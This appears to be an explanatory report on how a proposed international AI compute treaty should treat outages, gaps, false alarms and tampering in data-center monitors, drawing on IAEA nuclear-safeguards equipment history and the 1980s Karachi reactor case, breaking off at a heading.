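# How an AI compute treaty should handle monitor outages and false alarms

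## What would treaty monitors in a data center do, and why does their failure matter?

An AI compute treaty is a proposed agreement between states to limit AI development by restricting their use of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. No such treaty is in force. Most designs rely on monitors, which are instruments that a rival state or an international body would install in data centers to find out what the chips there are doing. The host is the party whose data center holds the monitors, either a state or a company under its jurisdiction. The verifier is the party that relies on the monitors to judge compliance.

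Interest in such agreements grew in the summer of 2026. On July 28, leading figures from the major AI developers sent a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) covered the letter and cited experts who said no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. Some of these experts favored a deal similar to nuclear arms control treaties, with verification and mutual limits. Such a deal would rely on equipment that sometimes breaks and sometimes raises false alarms, so it would need rules for both.

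### Why the proposals target compute

Chips are probably the easiest part of AI development to watch. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that all AI development relies on chips and that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites.

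But knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are being used for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes one design for a network monitor, notes that compute is much more dual-use than fissile material. The same rack can run a permitted model for customers in the morning and train a prohibited one at night. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes two things a verifier might check. The first is that monitored chips only do inference, meaning that they run permitted models and train nothing. The second is that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a ceiling on the number of operations. This second approach is harder to verify but lets some training continue.

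Either way, the verifier does a kind of bookkeeping. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, the host keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the register by several methods, and the host then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Monitors supply the evidence for the tests, and chip-hours in any period they fail to cover count as unexplained.

### What each monitor records

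A network tap copies the traffic that passes through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps, but a treaty tap also has to satisfy a host that does not want a rival reading its customers' data. In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposes that the tap send the verifier only hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the traffic. Nobody can reconstruct the traffic from a hash, but if the host later presents different traffic, the hashes will not match.

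Analog sensors measure physical side effects of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists a meter on the power feed, an antenna, a microphone and a thermal camera. Their readings reach the verifier without passing through any chip or software under the host's control, but they are coarse. In the worst case, power readings alone on Nvidia A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. That figure fell to about 6 percent under the tightest conditions the researchers considered, which included re-running the declared work.

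Cameras and seals monitor the building and the hardware. Cameras show who enters, which devices they touch and whether chips leave. A seal shows whether anyone has opened what it closes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses both. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* describes an electronic seal that sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fiber and logs the time of every opening. Cameras and seals are meant to maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets them rely on an earlier measurement without repeating it. An inspector who has counted the chips in a hall does not need to recount them if the cameras and seals show that none has moved.

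Recomputation, or replay, checks the other records. The verifier picks a piece of work at random, and trusted computers run it again to see whether it gives the recorded output. Honest work sometimes fails this check because AI chips can produce slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that co-hosted a meeting of verification researchers in May, describes this problem in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Researchers at the meeting presented a prototype that overcomes it, but a treaty would need the prototype to work on every model and every type of chip that a host declares.

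### One day's data, from the cable to the verifier

Cankaya's draft is detailed enough to follow the data through, and each step has its own way of going wrong.

1. Users' requests enter a group of servers over a tapped cable, and the answers leave the same way. The tap hashes everything that crosses, all day long. If it loses power the hashing stops, and nobody can make an equally trustworthy record afterwards. Cankaya lists how to power the taps among the open questions.
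2. The hashes leave by optical fiber. On the way they pass through a gateway that the host controls, which strips out any secret signal a dishonest tap might be sending. The verifier's equipment gets a copy back to confirm that the hashes survived intact. So the verifier depends on a piece of the host's own hardware, and a fault in it can silence a tap that is working perfectly.
3. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived. The host also keeps the underlying traffic, or the means of reproducing it exactly, and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which piece of work. A dead disk or a mislabeled file causes no visible trouble at this point.
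4. Days or months later the verifier names some hashes at random. The host must feed the matching data into an isolated computing room on the site. Missing data, or data that do not fit the hash, mean in Cankaya's scheme that the host has failed the challenge outright, and this is where the dead disk comes to light.
5. In the room, at least three separate computing clusters re-run the work. The host trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. If the output differs from the record, the host may have described the work falsely, the work may have been something else altogether, or the set-up may have a technical problem.
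6. The clusters compare verdicts and release a minimal result. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and the disagreement itself starts an investigation.

A working tap produces a steady stream of hashes, so the verifier soon notices if the stream stops. Failures are harder to notice in some other instruments. Cankaya proposes that the sensors that listen for suspicious radio or acoustic signals send the verifier only alarms. The verifier then can't tell a dead sensor from a working one that has detected nothing suspicious, at least until an inspector tests it.

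### Outages, gaps, spurious alerts and tampering

A treaty that called all of these "failures" would cause problems, because they need different responses.

An outage is a period in which a monitor produces no usable data. It does not always cause the verifier to lose information. If the isolated computing room breaks down for a week, the hashes and the host's records remain available, and the verifier can issue its challenges later.

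A gap is a period in which no working monitor covers some activity, so the verifier cannot tell what happened. A failed tap causes a gap if nothing else monitors the same servers. If the tap covers 10,000 chips, a one-day outage adds 240,000 chip-hours to the total that the verifier cannot account for. An outage matters less when a second instrument covers the same activity, which is the argument for layered monitoring.

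A false alarm, or spurious alert, is an alert raised when no violation took place. The most concrete evidence on false alarms comes from a November 2026 experiment reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. The monitor compared each five-second stretch with a reference (earlier recordings of the operator's declared work) and raised an alarm when three stretches out of five did not resemble it. On a test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden inside declared inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

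That last figure makes the method look a little better than it is, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during the half hour when the chip was serving a model, but that test was too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. The method also needs a good reference. In a rougher side test, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of a single day's recording, and checks against them flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. An alarm means that the chip did something unlike the declaration, not that the host has cheated. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which opens an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

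Tampering is deliberate interference with a monitor or its data. Unlike the other events, it depends on intent, which instruments seldom record. For example, a severed fiber causes the same outage whether a contractor cut it by mistake or a minister ordered it cut.

A monitor can also deliver normal-looking data while detecting nothing. Kimpson produced this failure with a badly assembled reference. One kind of flaw kept the monitor in alarm for 99.97 percent of the declared idle time, which a verifier would easily notice. With another, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so a verifier would have logged no outage despite a gap in coverage lasting the whole day. Kimpson exposed the fault by feeding the monitor work known to be training. A sound monitor flagged all of it, while the faulty one flagged 0.17 percent. Kimpson warns that a monitor can pass this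 simple test and still miss better-hidden work, so the test runs have to resemble the hidden work that the verifier is worried about.

### The dilemma

When a hash fails to match, the cause might be an attempt to cheat, a memory error from a cosmic ray, or software that misjudged an unusual case. Monitors can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

Treating every fault as cheating would undermine the agreement. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads daily, so if one check in a million wrongly flagged an honest workload, the verifier would make several false accusations a day. States would either stop believing the accusations or act on them. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on false accusations.

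Excusing every fault is no better, because it gives a cheater an excuse. These designs assume a covert adversary, one who will cheat only if the chance of being caught is low enough. In Cankaya's formulation, such a party holds back when the likelihood of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of detection is 80 percent and the penalty is five times the gain, the expected penalty is four times the gain and cheating is not worthwhile. If the cheater can pass off nine in ten detections as malfunctions, the expected penalty falls to 0.4 times the gain and cheating becomes worthwhile, even though the instruments work as well as before.

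The host also has reason to be suspicious, because it has to let a rival's devices into its data center, and a device can leak a little secret information each time it deliberately gives a wrong result. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on an allowed rate of faults, above which suspicion is raised. The draft also calls for testing to learn what typical false positives look like, and for a procedure in which the sides disclose information step by step until they can reliably tell whether the cause was error or malice. Cankaya leaves the details of that procedure open, as a partly political matter, and asks readers what the verification of nuclear and other weapons could contribute.

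### How far the technology had come by late 2026

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. By May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* gave a more optimistic assessment of technical feasibility, but it still described many approaches as not ready to deploy at scale.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the two hardware projects that have come closest to realistic conditions. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of racks with H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to attack Lucid's system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including negative findings. Those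 tests could eventually produce the failure data a treaty needs. The paper describes both projects as work in progress and gives no figures for how often the equipment breaks or raises false alarms.

Results since then are narrower. Kimpson tested only one chip, an H200 that Amodo hosts, running one model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports progress on FlashProve, a system that produces cryptographic proofs of which model generated a response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. In Cankaya's design, mature proofs would replace the isolated computing room, removing one source of breakdowns. The design would still need taps and sensors, because proofs about declared work do not detect undeclared work.

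In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks that if states signed a treaty now, a pause on training would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Monitors would later allow the sites to be turned back on. David is a self-described non-expert, but this judgment fits what the specialists say about readiness. If a data center may run only with working monitors, a host with a broken one could face an idle site as well as an accusation.

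No AI treaty has put monitors in a data center, so nobody knows how often they would fail, and laboratory tests lasting hours are too short to establish the rate. The closest long-term record comes from nuclear safeguards. The IAEA has for decades run unattended instruments inside facilities that belong to the states it is checking. In about 2016, it reported having more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place, and around 160 unattended radiation-monitoring systems in over 40 countries.

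## How often has nuclear monitoring equipment failed, and what did inspectors do about it?

The IAEA's published reliability figures are good and have improved. In 1986 its main surveillance camera was 95.7 percent reliable. In the year to June 2025 its cameras, radiation instruments and electronic seals together failed in fewer than one use in a thousand. But the two figures count different things, and neither shows what a treaty drafter would most like to know, which is how long a failed instrument stayed out of service. The history behind the figures is more useful, especially the case of cameras that passed their field tests and then stopped keeping the correct date.

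### Film cameras, and what to count

Richter's *Containment and Surveillance* reports that the IAEA had about 60 optical surveillance systems by early 1976, most of them film cameras that took one frame at a time. From 1978 its main instrument was the Twin Minolta, a pair of Super 8 movie cameras. Each film held up to 7,200 frames, enough for 25 days at one frame every five minutes.

Hooper and Kerr (1984), in *An Analysis of IAEA Surveillance Camera Reliability*, estimated the cameras' time to failure and frames to failure, and concluded that frames were the more useful measure. Their model assumed a constant hazard, meaning that a camera that has taken 50,000 frames is no more likely to fail on the next frame than a new one. The chance of surviving *n* frames is then e^(−λn), where λ is the chance of failure per frame.

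Frames probably work better as a measure because a film camera wears when its shutter and film transport move, and hardly at all while it waits. *The modular integrated video system (MIVS)* (Gartner and Dawes, 1990) puts the Twin Minolta's reliability at 0.98 over 7,000 scenes. If the failure rate per frame is constant, that is about one failure in 350,000 frames. A system that takes one frame every five minutes needs more than three years to take that many, while one that takes a frame every minute needs eight months. The second system would therefore have five times as many failures per month, even though the machines are identical.

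A compute treaty would face the same choice between counting failures per month and per use. A network tap runs continuously, so failures per month describe it well enough. A recomputation system runs only when the verifier sends it a job, so its failures per month would depend mostly on how many jobs it received.

Hooper and Kerr also examined how the repair time for one camera affects the reliability of the whole system. With two cameras side by side, inspectors lose coverage only if the second stops before someone has fixed the first. A film camera could not signal that it had stopped, so the repair time included the wait for the next inspection.

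### The 1988 test of the two-recorder video system

By the late 1980s manufacturers had almost stopped making 8 mm film and cameras, and the IAEA had to replace its film cameras in about 290 facilities. Its experience with video had not been encouraging. Heaysman, Gaertner and colleagues reported in *Transition to CCTV Surveillance for Safeguards* that ten years of using television systems had shown the recorders to be the most critical components. Richter describes a Canadian system that stored pictures from several cameras on video discs and needed so much maintenance that its users eventually replaced it.

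The Modular Integrated Video System, or MIVS, had one camera and two tape recorders, which recorded alternate pictures. If one recorder broke, the system would lose only every second picture. According to Gartner and Dawes, the IAEA counted surveillance as maintained as long as the system never lost two pictures in a row.

The IAEA ran ten units at its headquarters from April to September 1988. They recorded more than 3 million scenes and never lost surveillance. In the field, a unit had to run unattended for about three months between inspections, or 26,000 scenes at one every five minutes, so the test was equivalent to about 115 inspection periods without a loss. This shows, with 90 percent confidence, that the system would lose surveillance in fewer than 2 percent of periods. Gartner and Dawes report a consistent figure, a reliability of over 0.98 for 26,000 scenes. The film system, with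 the constant hazard worked out above, would have had a reliability of about 0.93 over the same number of scenes.

Some parts malfunctioned during the tests. Laszlo and Goldman (1989), in *Reliability Analysis of the Modular Integrated System*, found that one recorder had stopped operating for a comparatively long period. They treated each unit as two recorders working in parallel and estimated its reliability by resampling, or drawing repeatedly from the test data to see how much the answer varies. They used the same technique to work out how much such a temporary stoppage matters.

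Tape recorders did not fail at a constant rate either. Dawes (1989), in *Video Tape Recorder Reliability Requirements for the Modular Integrated Video System (MIVS)*, pooled results from more than 165 recorders and 14 million scenes, and found that the failure rate changed significantly as the number of recorded scenes grew. The IAEA decided to replace the recorders in its field units every two years, an interval based partly on the test data and partly on cost.

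Field conditions turned out to be harder than headquarters tests, which can't reproduce the power supply, heat, radiation and staff of a nuclear plant. *Testing New Surveillance Equipment for Safeguards Applications* (Fortakov, Gaertner and colleagues, 1997) reported that some of the systems then in use, particularly single-channel television systems, accounted for a significant part of all surveillance failures. The paper doesn't name the models, but MIVS was probably among them, since it had one camera and had been in routine use since 1991.

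### The digital cameras that lost the date

The IAEA therefore tested the next generation, which was digital, in working nuclear facilities. According to Fortakov and colleagues, the goal was to test each candidate system for at least 150 unit-months (a unit-month is one unit running for one month). If a system ran for 150 unit-months without an equipment failure, the IAEA could be 90 percent confident that a unit would average more than 65 months between failures.

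*Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, reports that digital cameras completed 170 unit-months of testing with one failure, in 1997, when a camera altered and corrupted its data. Engineers suspected bad grounding between the camera and its server. The IAEA approved the cameras in July 1998, soon began to install them, and had just over 200 in place by about 2001. The test result was good, but at that failure rate 200 cameras would produce about 14 failures a year.

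Over the following year, some cameras began stamping images with the wrong date and time or losing their internal settings. Inspectors compare surveillance images with what the operator declared for that day, so an image with the wrong date is much less useful. The designer suspected an oscillator circuit and in December 1999 released new firmware, the software built into the camera. The IAEA expected the failures to end once every camera had the new firmware, but between March and June 2000, upgraded cameras failed in the same way.

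Investigators spent the next two months collecting data and trying to provoke the fault with magnetic pulses, electrical disturbances and communication tests, but none of these reproduced it. In August the Fraunhofer Institute bombarded a camera with neutrons, and the full range of symptoms appeared. The evidence now pointed strongly to single event upsets, in which a charged particle passes through a chip and leaves a trail of electric charge that can alter stored data or interrupt a program. The cosmic-ray memory errors that Cankaya describes in AI chips are the same kind of fault, though a reactor hall is a far harsher environment than a data center.

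The designer had not built the cameras to withstand radiation because the IAEA's specifications and test criteria did not mention radiation resistance. During 2000 the IAEA was also installing them in places with high neutron dose rates. The earlier field test was probably accurate for the sites it covered, but the IAEA then installed the cameras at other sites.

The US program that supports IAEA safeguards paid for independent tests of eight camera systems at Wyle Laboratories. The systems withstood humidity, heat, vibration and one-second power interruptions. They also withstood fast electrical transients of 750 volts, but not of 900. Neutron radiation from a reactor caused upsets at one level and made the systems stop working at ten times that level. Pepper and colleagues list four possible remedies, none of which they consider optimal: moving the electronics out of the reactor containment,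 hardening the circuits, shielding the camera, or redesigning the system to tolerate many upsets. The IAEA's corrective program also included a software audit and access to instruments for measuring conditions at a site before installing equipment there. Information about site conditions had previously been gathered informally, and Wyle had received the environmental data for its tests by telephone.

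Finding and correcting the fault cost the US program more than $500,000, not counting the independent tests. The IAEA was spending about $2.5 million a year on the cameras at the time. For a treaty, the delay matters more than the money. Experts from several countries, all on the same side, took roughly two years to explain an innocent fault, and they got the diagnosis wrong once along the way. The fault produced wrong dates and corrupted data, which a clumsy forgery could also produce, so two rival states would have had to decide what to believe before the cause was known.

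### What 99.9 percent availability means

The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) records that the agency was replacing obsolete equipment that year with its Next Generation Surveillance System. The performance figures the IAEA has published since then combine all the main types of instrument. The IAEA (2020) reported that its digital cameras, radiation-measuring instruments, unattended monitoring systems and electronic seals exceeded a target of 99 percent availability in 2019. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts the figure above 99.9 percent for July 2024 to June 2025.

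| Equipment | Period and setting | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Minolta film cameras | 1986, in service | IAEA-wide | 95.7% reliable, human failures included (Heaysman and colleagues) |
| MIVS video | April to September 1988, IAEA headquarters | 10 units, over 3 million scenes | Surveillance never lost (Gartner and Dawes) |
| First digital cameras | Field tests before approval in July 1998 | 170 unit-months | One failure (Pepper and colleagues) |
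| Cameras, radiation instruments, unattended systems and electronic seals | 2019, in service | IAEA-wide | Over 99% of uses without failure (IAEA) |
| The same four types | July 2024 to June 2025, in service | IAEA-wide | Over 99.9% of uses without failure (IAEA) |

In a footnote in both reports, the IAEA defines availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses. If the IAEA used a thousand systems and one failed, availability would be 99.9 percent whether a technician restored that system within an hour or it stayed down for three months. Most engineers use "availability" for the share of time a system works, in which case 99.9 percent would mean less than nine hours of downtime a year for each instrument.

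The reports also don't define a "use", so outsiders can't convert the figure into hours. A portable detector that an inspector switches on for an afternoon may count the same as a camera that runs all winter. The figure also counts failures of whole systems, and the IAEA attributes its high level partly to redundancy. If one of two recorders fails and the other keeps working, as in the MIVS tests, the system may not count as having failed. A worldwide average also doesn't show whether failures cluster at a few sites, which matters because a cheater would need a long gap at only one site.

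So the figure is evidence that good maintenance can make failures rare, but a drafter can't copy it into a treaty as a limit on downtime. Installing, maintaining and supporting equipment took 1,133 days of field work in 2019, not counting travel, and the IAEA sent out about 7,000 pieces of equipment. By mid-2025 it had about 55,600 items in its inventory, for which it had paid more than €259 million. It expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing them will cost more than its usual contributions cover.

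Repairs depend on the host state too. In 2019 the IAEA had trouble at customs with 14 percent of its equipment shipments to countries outside the European Union, mainly in five states. A monitor can stay broken while its replacement is held at customs. Inspectors depend on the equipment even more where they can't travel. The IAEA says that in Ukraine, remote data collection, unattended monitors and cameras have helped maintain continuity of knowledge at facilities its inspectors had difficulty reaching.

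### What made the instruments fail

Neither the 2020 nor the 2025 report breaks failures down by cause. But the database that Fortakov and colleagues set up for the digital field tests separated equipment failures from failures with other causes, so the IAEA has been able to make at least that distinction since the 1990s.

People may have caused roughly half of the failures of the Twin Minolta film cameras. The cameras' 95.7 percent reliability in 1986 included human failures, while the table that Gartner and Dawes published gives 98 percent. The estimate assumes that the second figure covers only equipment failures and that both figures refer to similar periods of use. Both assumptions are uncertain, and the figures don't show whether these people were inspectors, technicians or plant staff.

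Designers have prepared for power loss more than for any other cause of failure. MIVS ran on mains electricity and had a backup battery that lasted at least three hours. It logged a power loss as possible tampering, as it did when someone opened its console. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Standardization and Integration of Unattended and Remote Monitoring Systems* describes an October 2002 workshop where IAEA staff and equipment makers discussed power again. Under the draft guidelines, batteries should again last at least three hours, now so that computers could shut down in an orderly way. Participants asked whether a system should shut down as soon as the plant lost power or only when its battery was nearly empty. The IAEA required an immediate shutdown, which presumably protects the stored data but reduces coverage.

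Recording and storage were the weak point of video, and they remain a separate risk from the sensor because a disk can fill up or fail while the camera still works. The 2002 guidelines called for 100 days of storage, slightly more than the three months Richter gives as a typical interval between inspections. In the digital designs Richter describes, the camera or sensor unit authenticates and stores its own data, so nothing is lost if the cables, computers and network links behind it break down for a while. The IAEA can also use ordinary commercial products for those parts and let outside contractors repair them.

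Clock drift and aging software cause subtler problems. The workshop compared trusted clocks with clocks that drift, particularly when part of a system is out of operation for a long time. If two instruments record different times, an innocent event can look suspicious. By 2002 Microsoft no longer supported Windows NT 4.0, which ran the IAEA's data-collecting computers. The guidelines asked for accelerated testing equivalent to ten years of life, but several participants objected that manufacturers often support a product for only five to seven years. Treaty monitors in data centers would probably face this problem sooner, because operators replace their chips every few years.

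The IAEA listed heat, humidity and poor-quality power as environmental hazards from the start, but it missed radiation as a cause of camera failures. A data center has little radiation, but it has other hazards, such as strong electromagnetic noise and constant hardware changes. The camera episode suggests that the dangerous condition will be one that the specification omits.

Some failures come from how people install or handle equipment, and the suspected grounding fault of 1997 may be an example. Hosts have also interfered with equipment deliberately, which is a separate problem. The public record has no count of ordinary accidents, such as a contractor unplugging the wrong cable, so a verifier has no baseline for judging whether a particular host has too many.

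### What inspectors do after a gap

Inspectors first have to find the failure. With MIVS, an inspector took the tapes to a review station that counted missed scenes, tamper events and any loss of video longer than 15 seconds, and could be set to stop at each one. The MIVS unit also kept an electronic log, which the inspector printed out at every visit. Inspectors using this method could discover a failure as much as three months after it happened. Many newer systems send data to IAEA offices, including data on their own condition, so staff can notice that an instrument is deteriorating and send someone before it fails. But in 2019 some states refused to let the IAEA transfer safeguards data to its headquarters.

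The inspector then looks at whatever record survives. The second recorder may have caught the missing scenes, or another camera or a radiation monitor may have covered the same route. If the surviving record can't rule out that someone moved material during the gap, the surveillance result is inconclusive. Sometimes the record is missing. Bloomberg (2021) reported that inspectors at a centrifuge workshop in Iran in 2021 found the recording unit and storage medium missing from the remains of a destroyed camera.

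When a camera over a store of fuel containers fails, inspectors can rely on the containers' seals. If the seal on each container is intact, nobody has opened them, and the earlier measurement of their contents still holds. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) reports that in 2009 inspectors removed and verified 19,662 seals and checked another 8,532 in place. Checking in place is quicker, and the IAEA is now introducing a new passive seal that inspectors can verify on the spot instead of sending it back to headquarters.

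If the seals don't settle the matter, inspectors measure the material again. Pepper and colleagues mention such re-verification as one of the costs of unreliable equipment. Inspectors have several levels of thoroughness to choose from:

- They count the items, such as fuel assemblies or containers, and check with radiation detectors that these contain what the operator declared. This reveals whether whole items are missing.
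- They weigh items and measure their radiation more precisely, to within a few percent, which reveals whether someone has removed part of the contents.
- They take samples for chemical and physical analysis, with errors typically below 1 percent. This can reveal small amounts taken over a long time.

The last of these is slow. In 2019 the median time between taking a uranium sample and completing the evaluation report was 113 days. In the same year, the IAEA found statistically significant imbalances in 21 of the areas for which operators keep separate material accounts. These were signs of bias, poor measurement or poor bookkeeping, but the IAEA found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material.

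Some material is also hard for inspectors to reach. Richter notes that operators put spent fuel into thick-walled casks for long-term storage and do not intend to open them for periodic stocktaking. The IAEA relies more heavily on seals and cameras for these stores, and at several sites it has approved dual systems so that the record continues if one fails. It is also developing ways to look inside closed containers. By 2019, a tomography instrument, which builds an image from gamma rays, had verified individual spent fuel pins in closed containers under water.

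Sometimes inspectors can't recover the knowledge in time and miss their inspection goal for the period. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) notes that a missed goal is not in itself evidence of diversion.

### Putting failure into a model of detection

Estimates of how likely a safeguards system is to catch a cheater often assume that the instruments work. In *Reliability engineering approach to probabilistic proliferation resistance analysis*, a thesis at Texas A&M University, Cronholm (2012) used reliability engineering to analyze how unattended monitoring systems could fail in a safeguards design for a fuel cycle facility, which served an example sodium-cooled fast reactor. Cronholm included the chance of failure in a broader model of the facility's proliferation resistance, meaning how hard it would be for the host state to divert material without detection. Cronholm also compared the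 monitoring system's mean time to failure with and without duplicate components, and found that the system failed routinely unless it had them.

The result is plausible, but it comes from a model of one example design, so it supports the general point about redundancy better than it supports any particular number. Richter raises a more basic problem with such models, which is that inspectors can't determine a probability of detection where they make only qualitative observations or no measurements. They can calculate one where they regularly measure the material. A camera's chance of failing is easier to estimate than its chance of catching a diversion while it is working.

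Even so, a simple version of the calculation is helpful. Let *a* be the share of time in which an instrument works, *d* the chance that it detects a violation while working, and *b* the chance that inspectors discover the violation some other way if it happens during an outage. The overall chance of detection is then

*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

Suppose that an instrument works 95 percent of the time and detects 90 percent of violations while working. If inspectors can find 80 percent of the violations that happen during outages by re-measuring afterward, the overall chance of detection is 89.5 percent. If they can find none of them, it is 85.5 percent. The difference is only four percentage points because the formula assumes that violations and outages coincide by chance. But a host that knows the instrument is down, as it would after a power cut in its own building, can act during the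 outage. The chance of detection is then *b*, which is 80 percent in the first case and zero in the second.

### Why a data center is a harder case

For nuclear material, *b* is often high because the material lasts. If a store held ten containers of plutonium before the camera failed, an inspector can count and measure them afterward. This is also the IAEA's basic method. Its 2011 handbook describes cameras and seals as a complement to nuclear material accountancy and a backup for it. The IAEA can tolerate some camera failures because it doesn't usually base its conclusions on cameras alone.

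Even here, re-measurement shows only whether the declared material is still present, not everything the plant did during the gap. A reactor could have irradiated undeclared material in that time and still have all its declared fuel.

Computing resembles that exception. After a camera failure in a data center, inspectors can recount the chips, and if all of them are there, the verifier again knows where they are. But the recount doesn't establish what the chips did during the outage. A chip that has spent a week training a prohibited model is physically much the same as one that has spent it answering customers' questions. Training leaves no residue to weigh, and the host can copy the trained model onto a drive and take it elsewhere.

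The verifier is left with records, whose value depends on who made them and when. If the network tap was working, the verifier can still check the work later by rerunning it. But if the tap failed, the host could write a complete record afterward. Rerunning the work in that record would show that it produces the stated output, but not that the chips did it on the day in question. A power meter that was still running could narrow the possibilities, but only roughly.

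An AI treaty could probably learn most from the IAEA's newer instruments, which authenticate and store data inside the sensor unit, before a failure elsewhere can affect the data. A monitoring tap built this way could lose its link to the verifier for weeks and still deliver the full record later.

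## Have states used equipment failures as cover?

States may have used equipment failures as cover, but nobody has proved it in the three cases most relevant here. At a Pakistani reactor around 1981, surveillance equipment reportedly kept failing while the IAEA was losing track of the fuel. Several Russian stations that monitor the nuclear test ban stopped sending data in August 2019, within days of a nuclear accident. In Iran in 2021, a camera's recording disappeared after an attack on the workshop where the camera stood. Each loss had an innocent explanation that inspectors couldn't rule out. It was much easier to establish how the host behaved afterward, particularly whether it let inspectors restore the monitoring.

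### Pakistan's Karachi reactor, 1980 to 1983

The Karachi Nuclear Power Plant, or KANUPP, is a 137-megawatt reactor that Pakistan bought from Canada and placed under IAEA inspection. For years all of its fuel came from Canada, so inspectors could check it simply by adding up the fresh fuel, the spent fuel and the fuel inside the reactor, and comparing the total with the imports (Spector 1984, *Nuclear Proliferation Today*).

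Canada stopped supplying fuel and spare parts in 1976 because Pakistan would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Pakistan then built its own fuel plant, announced its completion in September 1980 and refused to let the IAEA monitor it. After that, the IAEA could no longer rely on counting declared fuel, because Pakistan could irradiate undeclared fuel without changing the count. To rule this out, the IAEA had to watch the reactor itself.

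In late September 1981, press reports described "anomalies" and "irregularities" at the plant, including problems accounting for spent fuel and a high failure rate of surveillance equipment. Spector relays these reports but doesn't say which devices failed, how many times, or how Pakistan explained the failures.

According to the CIA's *Warning Report* (1981), dated August 20, a preliminary analysis indicated that a large amount of irradiated fuel could have left the plant illicitly in recent months, possibly with enough plutonium for a nuclear explosive. The analysts were describing an opportunity for diversion and did not report that anyone had observed one. The CIA also reported that Pakistan had instructed its ambassador in Washington to tell US officials it would resist better safeguards at the plant.

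In October Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, told the Board of Governors that the agency could no longer certify that Pakistan had not diverted fuel from KANUPP. It was the agency's first such finding. Eklund's stated reason was Pakistan's new ability to make fuel, and *Some issues associated with Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP)* (Mian, 2000) gives the same cause. So the equipment failures probably didn't start the crisis. But the fuel plant made each failure more serious, because the fuel count could no longer reveal a diversion that a camera had missed.

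The IAEA asked Pakistan to let it move its video cameras and install electronic counters for the fuel bundles. In December 1981, Richard Kennedy, the US ambassador to the IAEA, told a Senate committee that the agency would be able to detect a diversion in Pakistan only with new cameras and more frequent visits (Ruby, 1981, *Diversion of nuclear fuel for arms may go undetected, U.S. admits*). Pakistan had agreed to some of the IAEA's requests by January 1982, and it accepted most of the new equipment that November. In March 1983 the IAEA considered itself able to safeguard the reactor again, after a gap of about two and a half years.

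Spector concludes that Pakistan probably couldn't have diverted enough plutonium for more than one or two devices, if it diverted any. In a normal year the reactor produced 24 kilograms of plutonium in its spent fuel, enough for three or four weapons. But it ran only intermittently until September 1982, the new plant reportedly made only trivial amounts of fuel, and the remaining safeguards would have blocked some ways of removing fuel.

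Mian's operating data for the reactor support this, because a reactor that generates less energy also makes less plutonium. The reactor's energy availability, roughly the share of its maximum output it could deliver, averaged 44 percent from 1973 to 1975. It was 6.2 percent in 1980, 17.5 percent in 1981 and 6.5 percent in 1982.

The same data make an innocent explanation of the equipment failures more believable. KANUPP had one of the worst operating records of any power reactor in the world, which Mian takes as a sign of poor management. Cameras depend on a plant's electricity and lighting, so more of them would probably fail in a plant where so much else broke down. A compute treaty would have the same difficulty, because a badly run data center could have a suspicious number of outages even if nobody there intended to cheat.

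The suspicion did Pakistan little harm. In late 1981 the US Congress lifted, for six years, a ban on aid to Pakistan and allowed a $3.2 billion deal to go ahead, which included the sale of forty F-16 aircraft. The United States wanted Pakistan as a counterweight to the Soviet troops in Afghanistan. The CIA had suggested in August that Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, might already have concluded that the IAEA's findings would not damage the arms deal. Washington later became stricter, and by April 1982 it had warned that aid would be at risk if Pakistan started reprocessing (extracting plutonium from spent fuel).

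### The missing recording at Karaj

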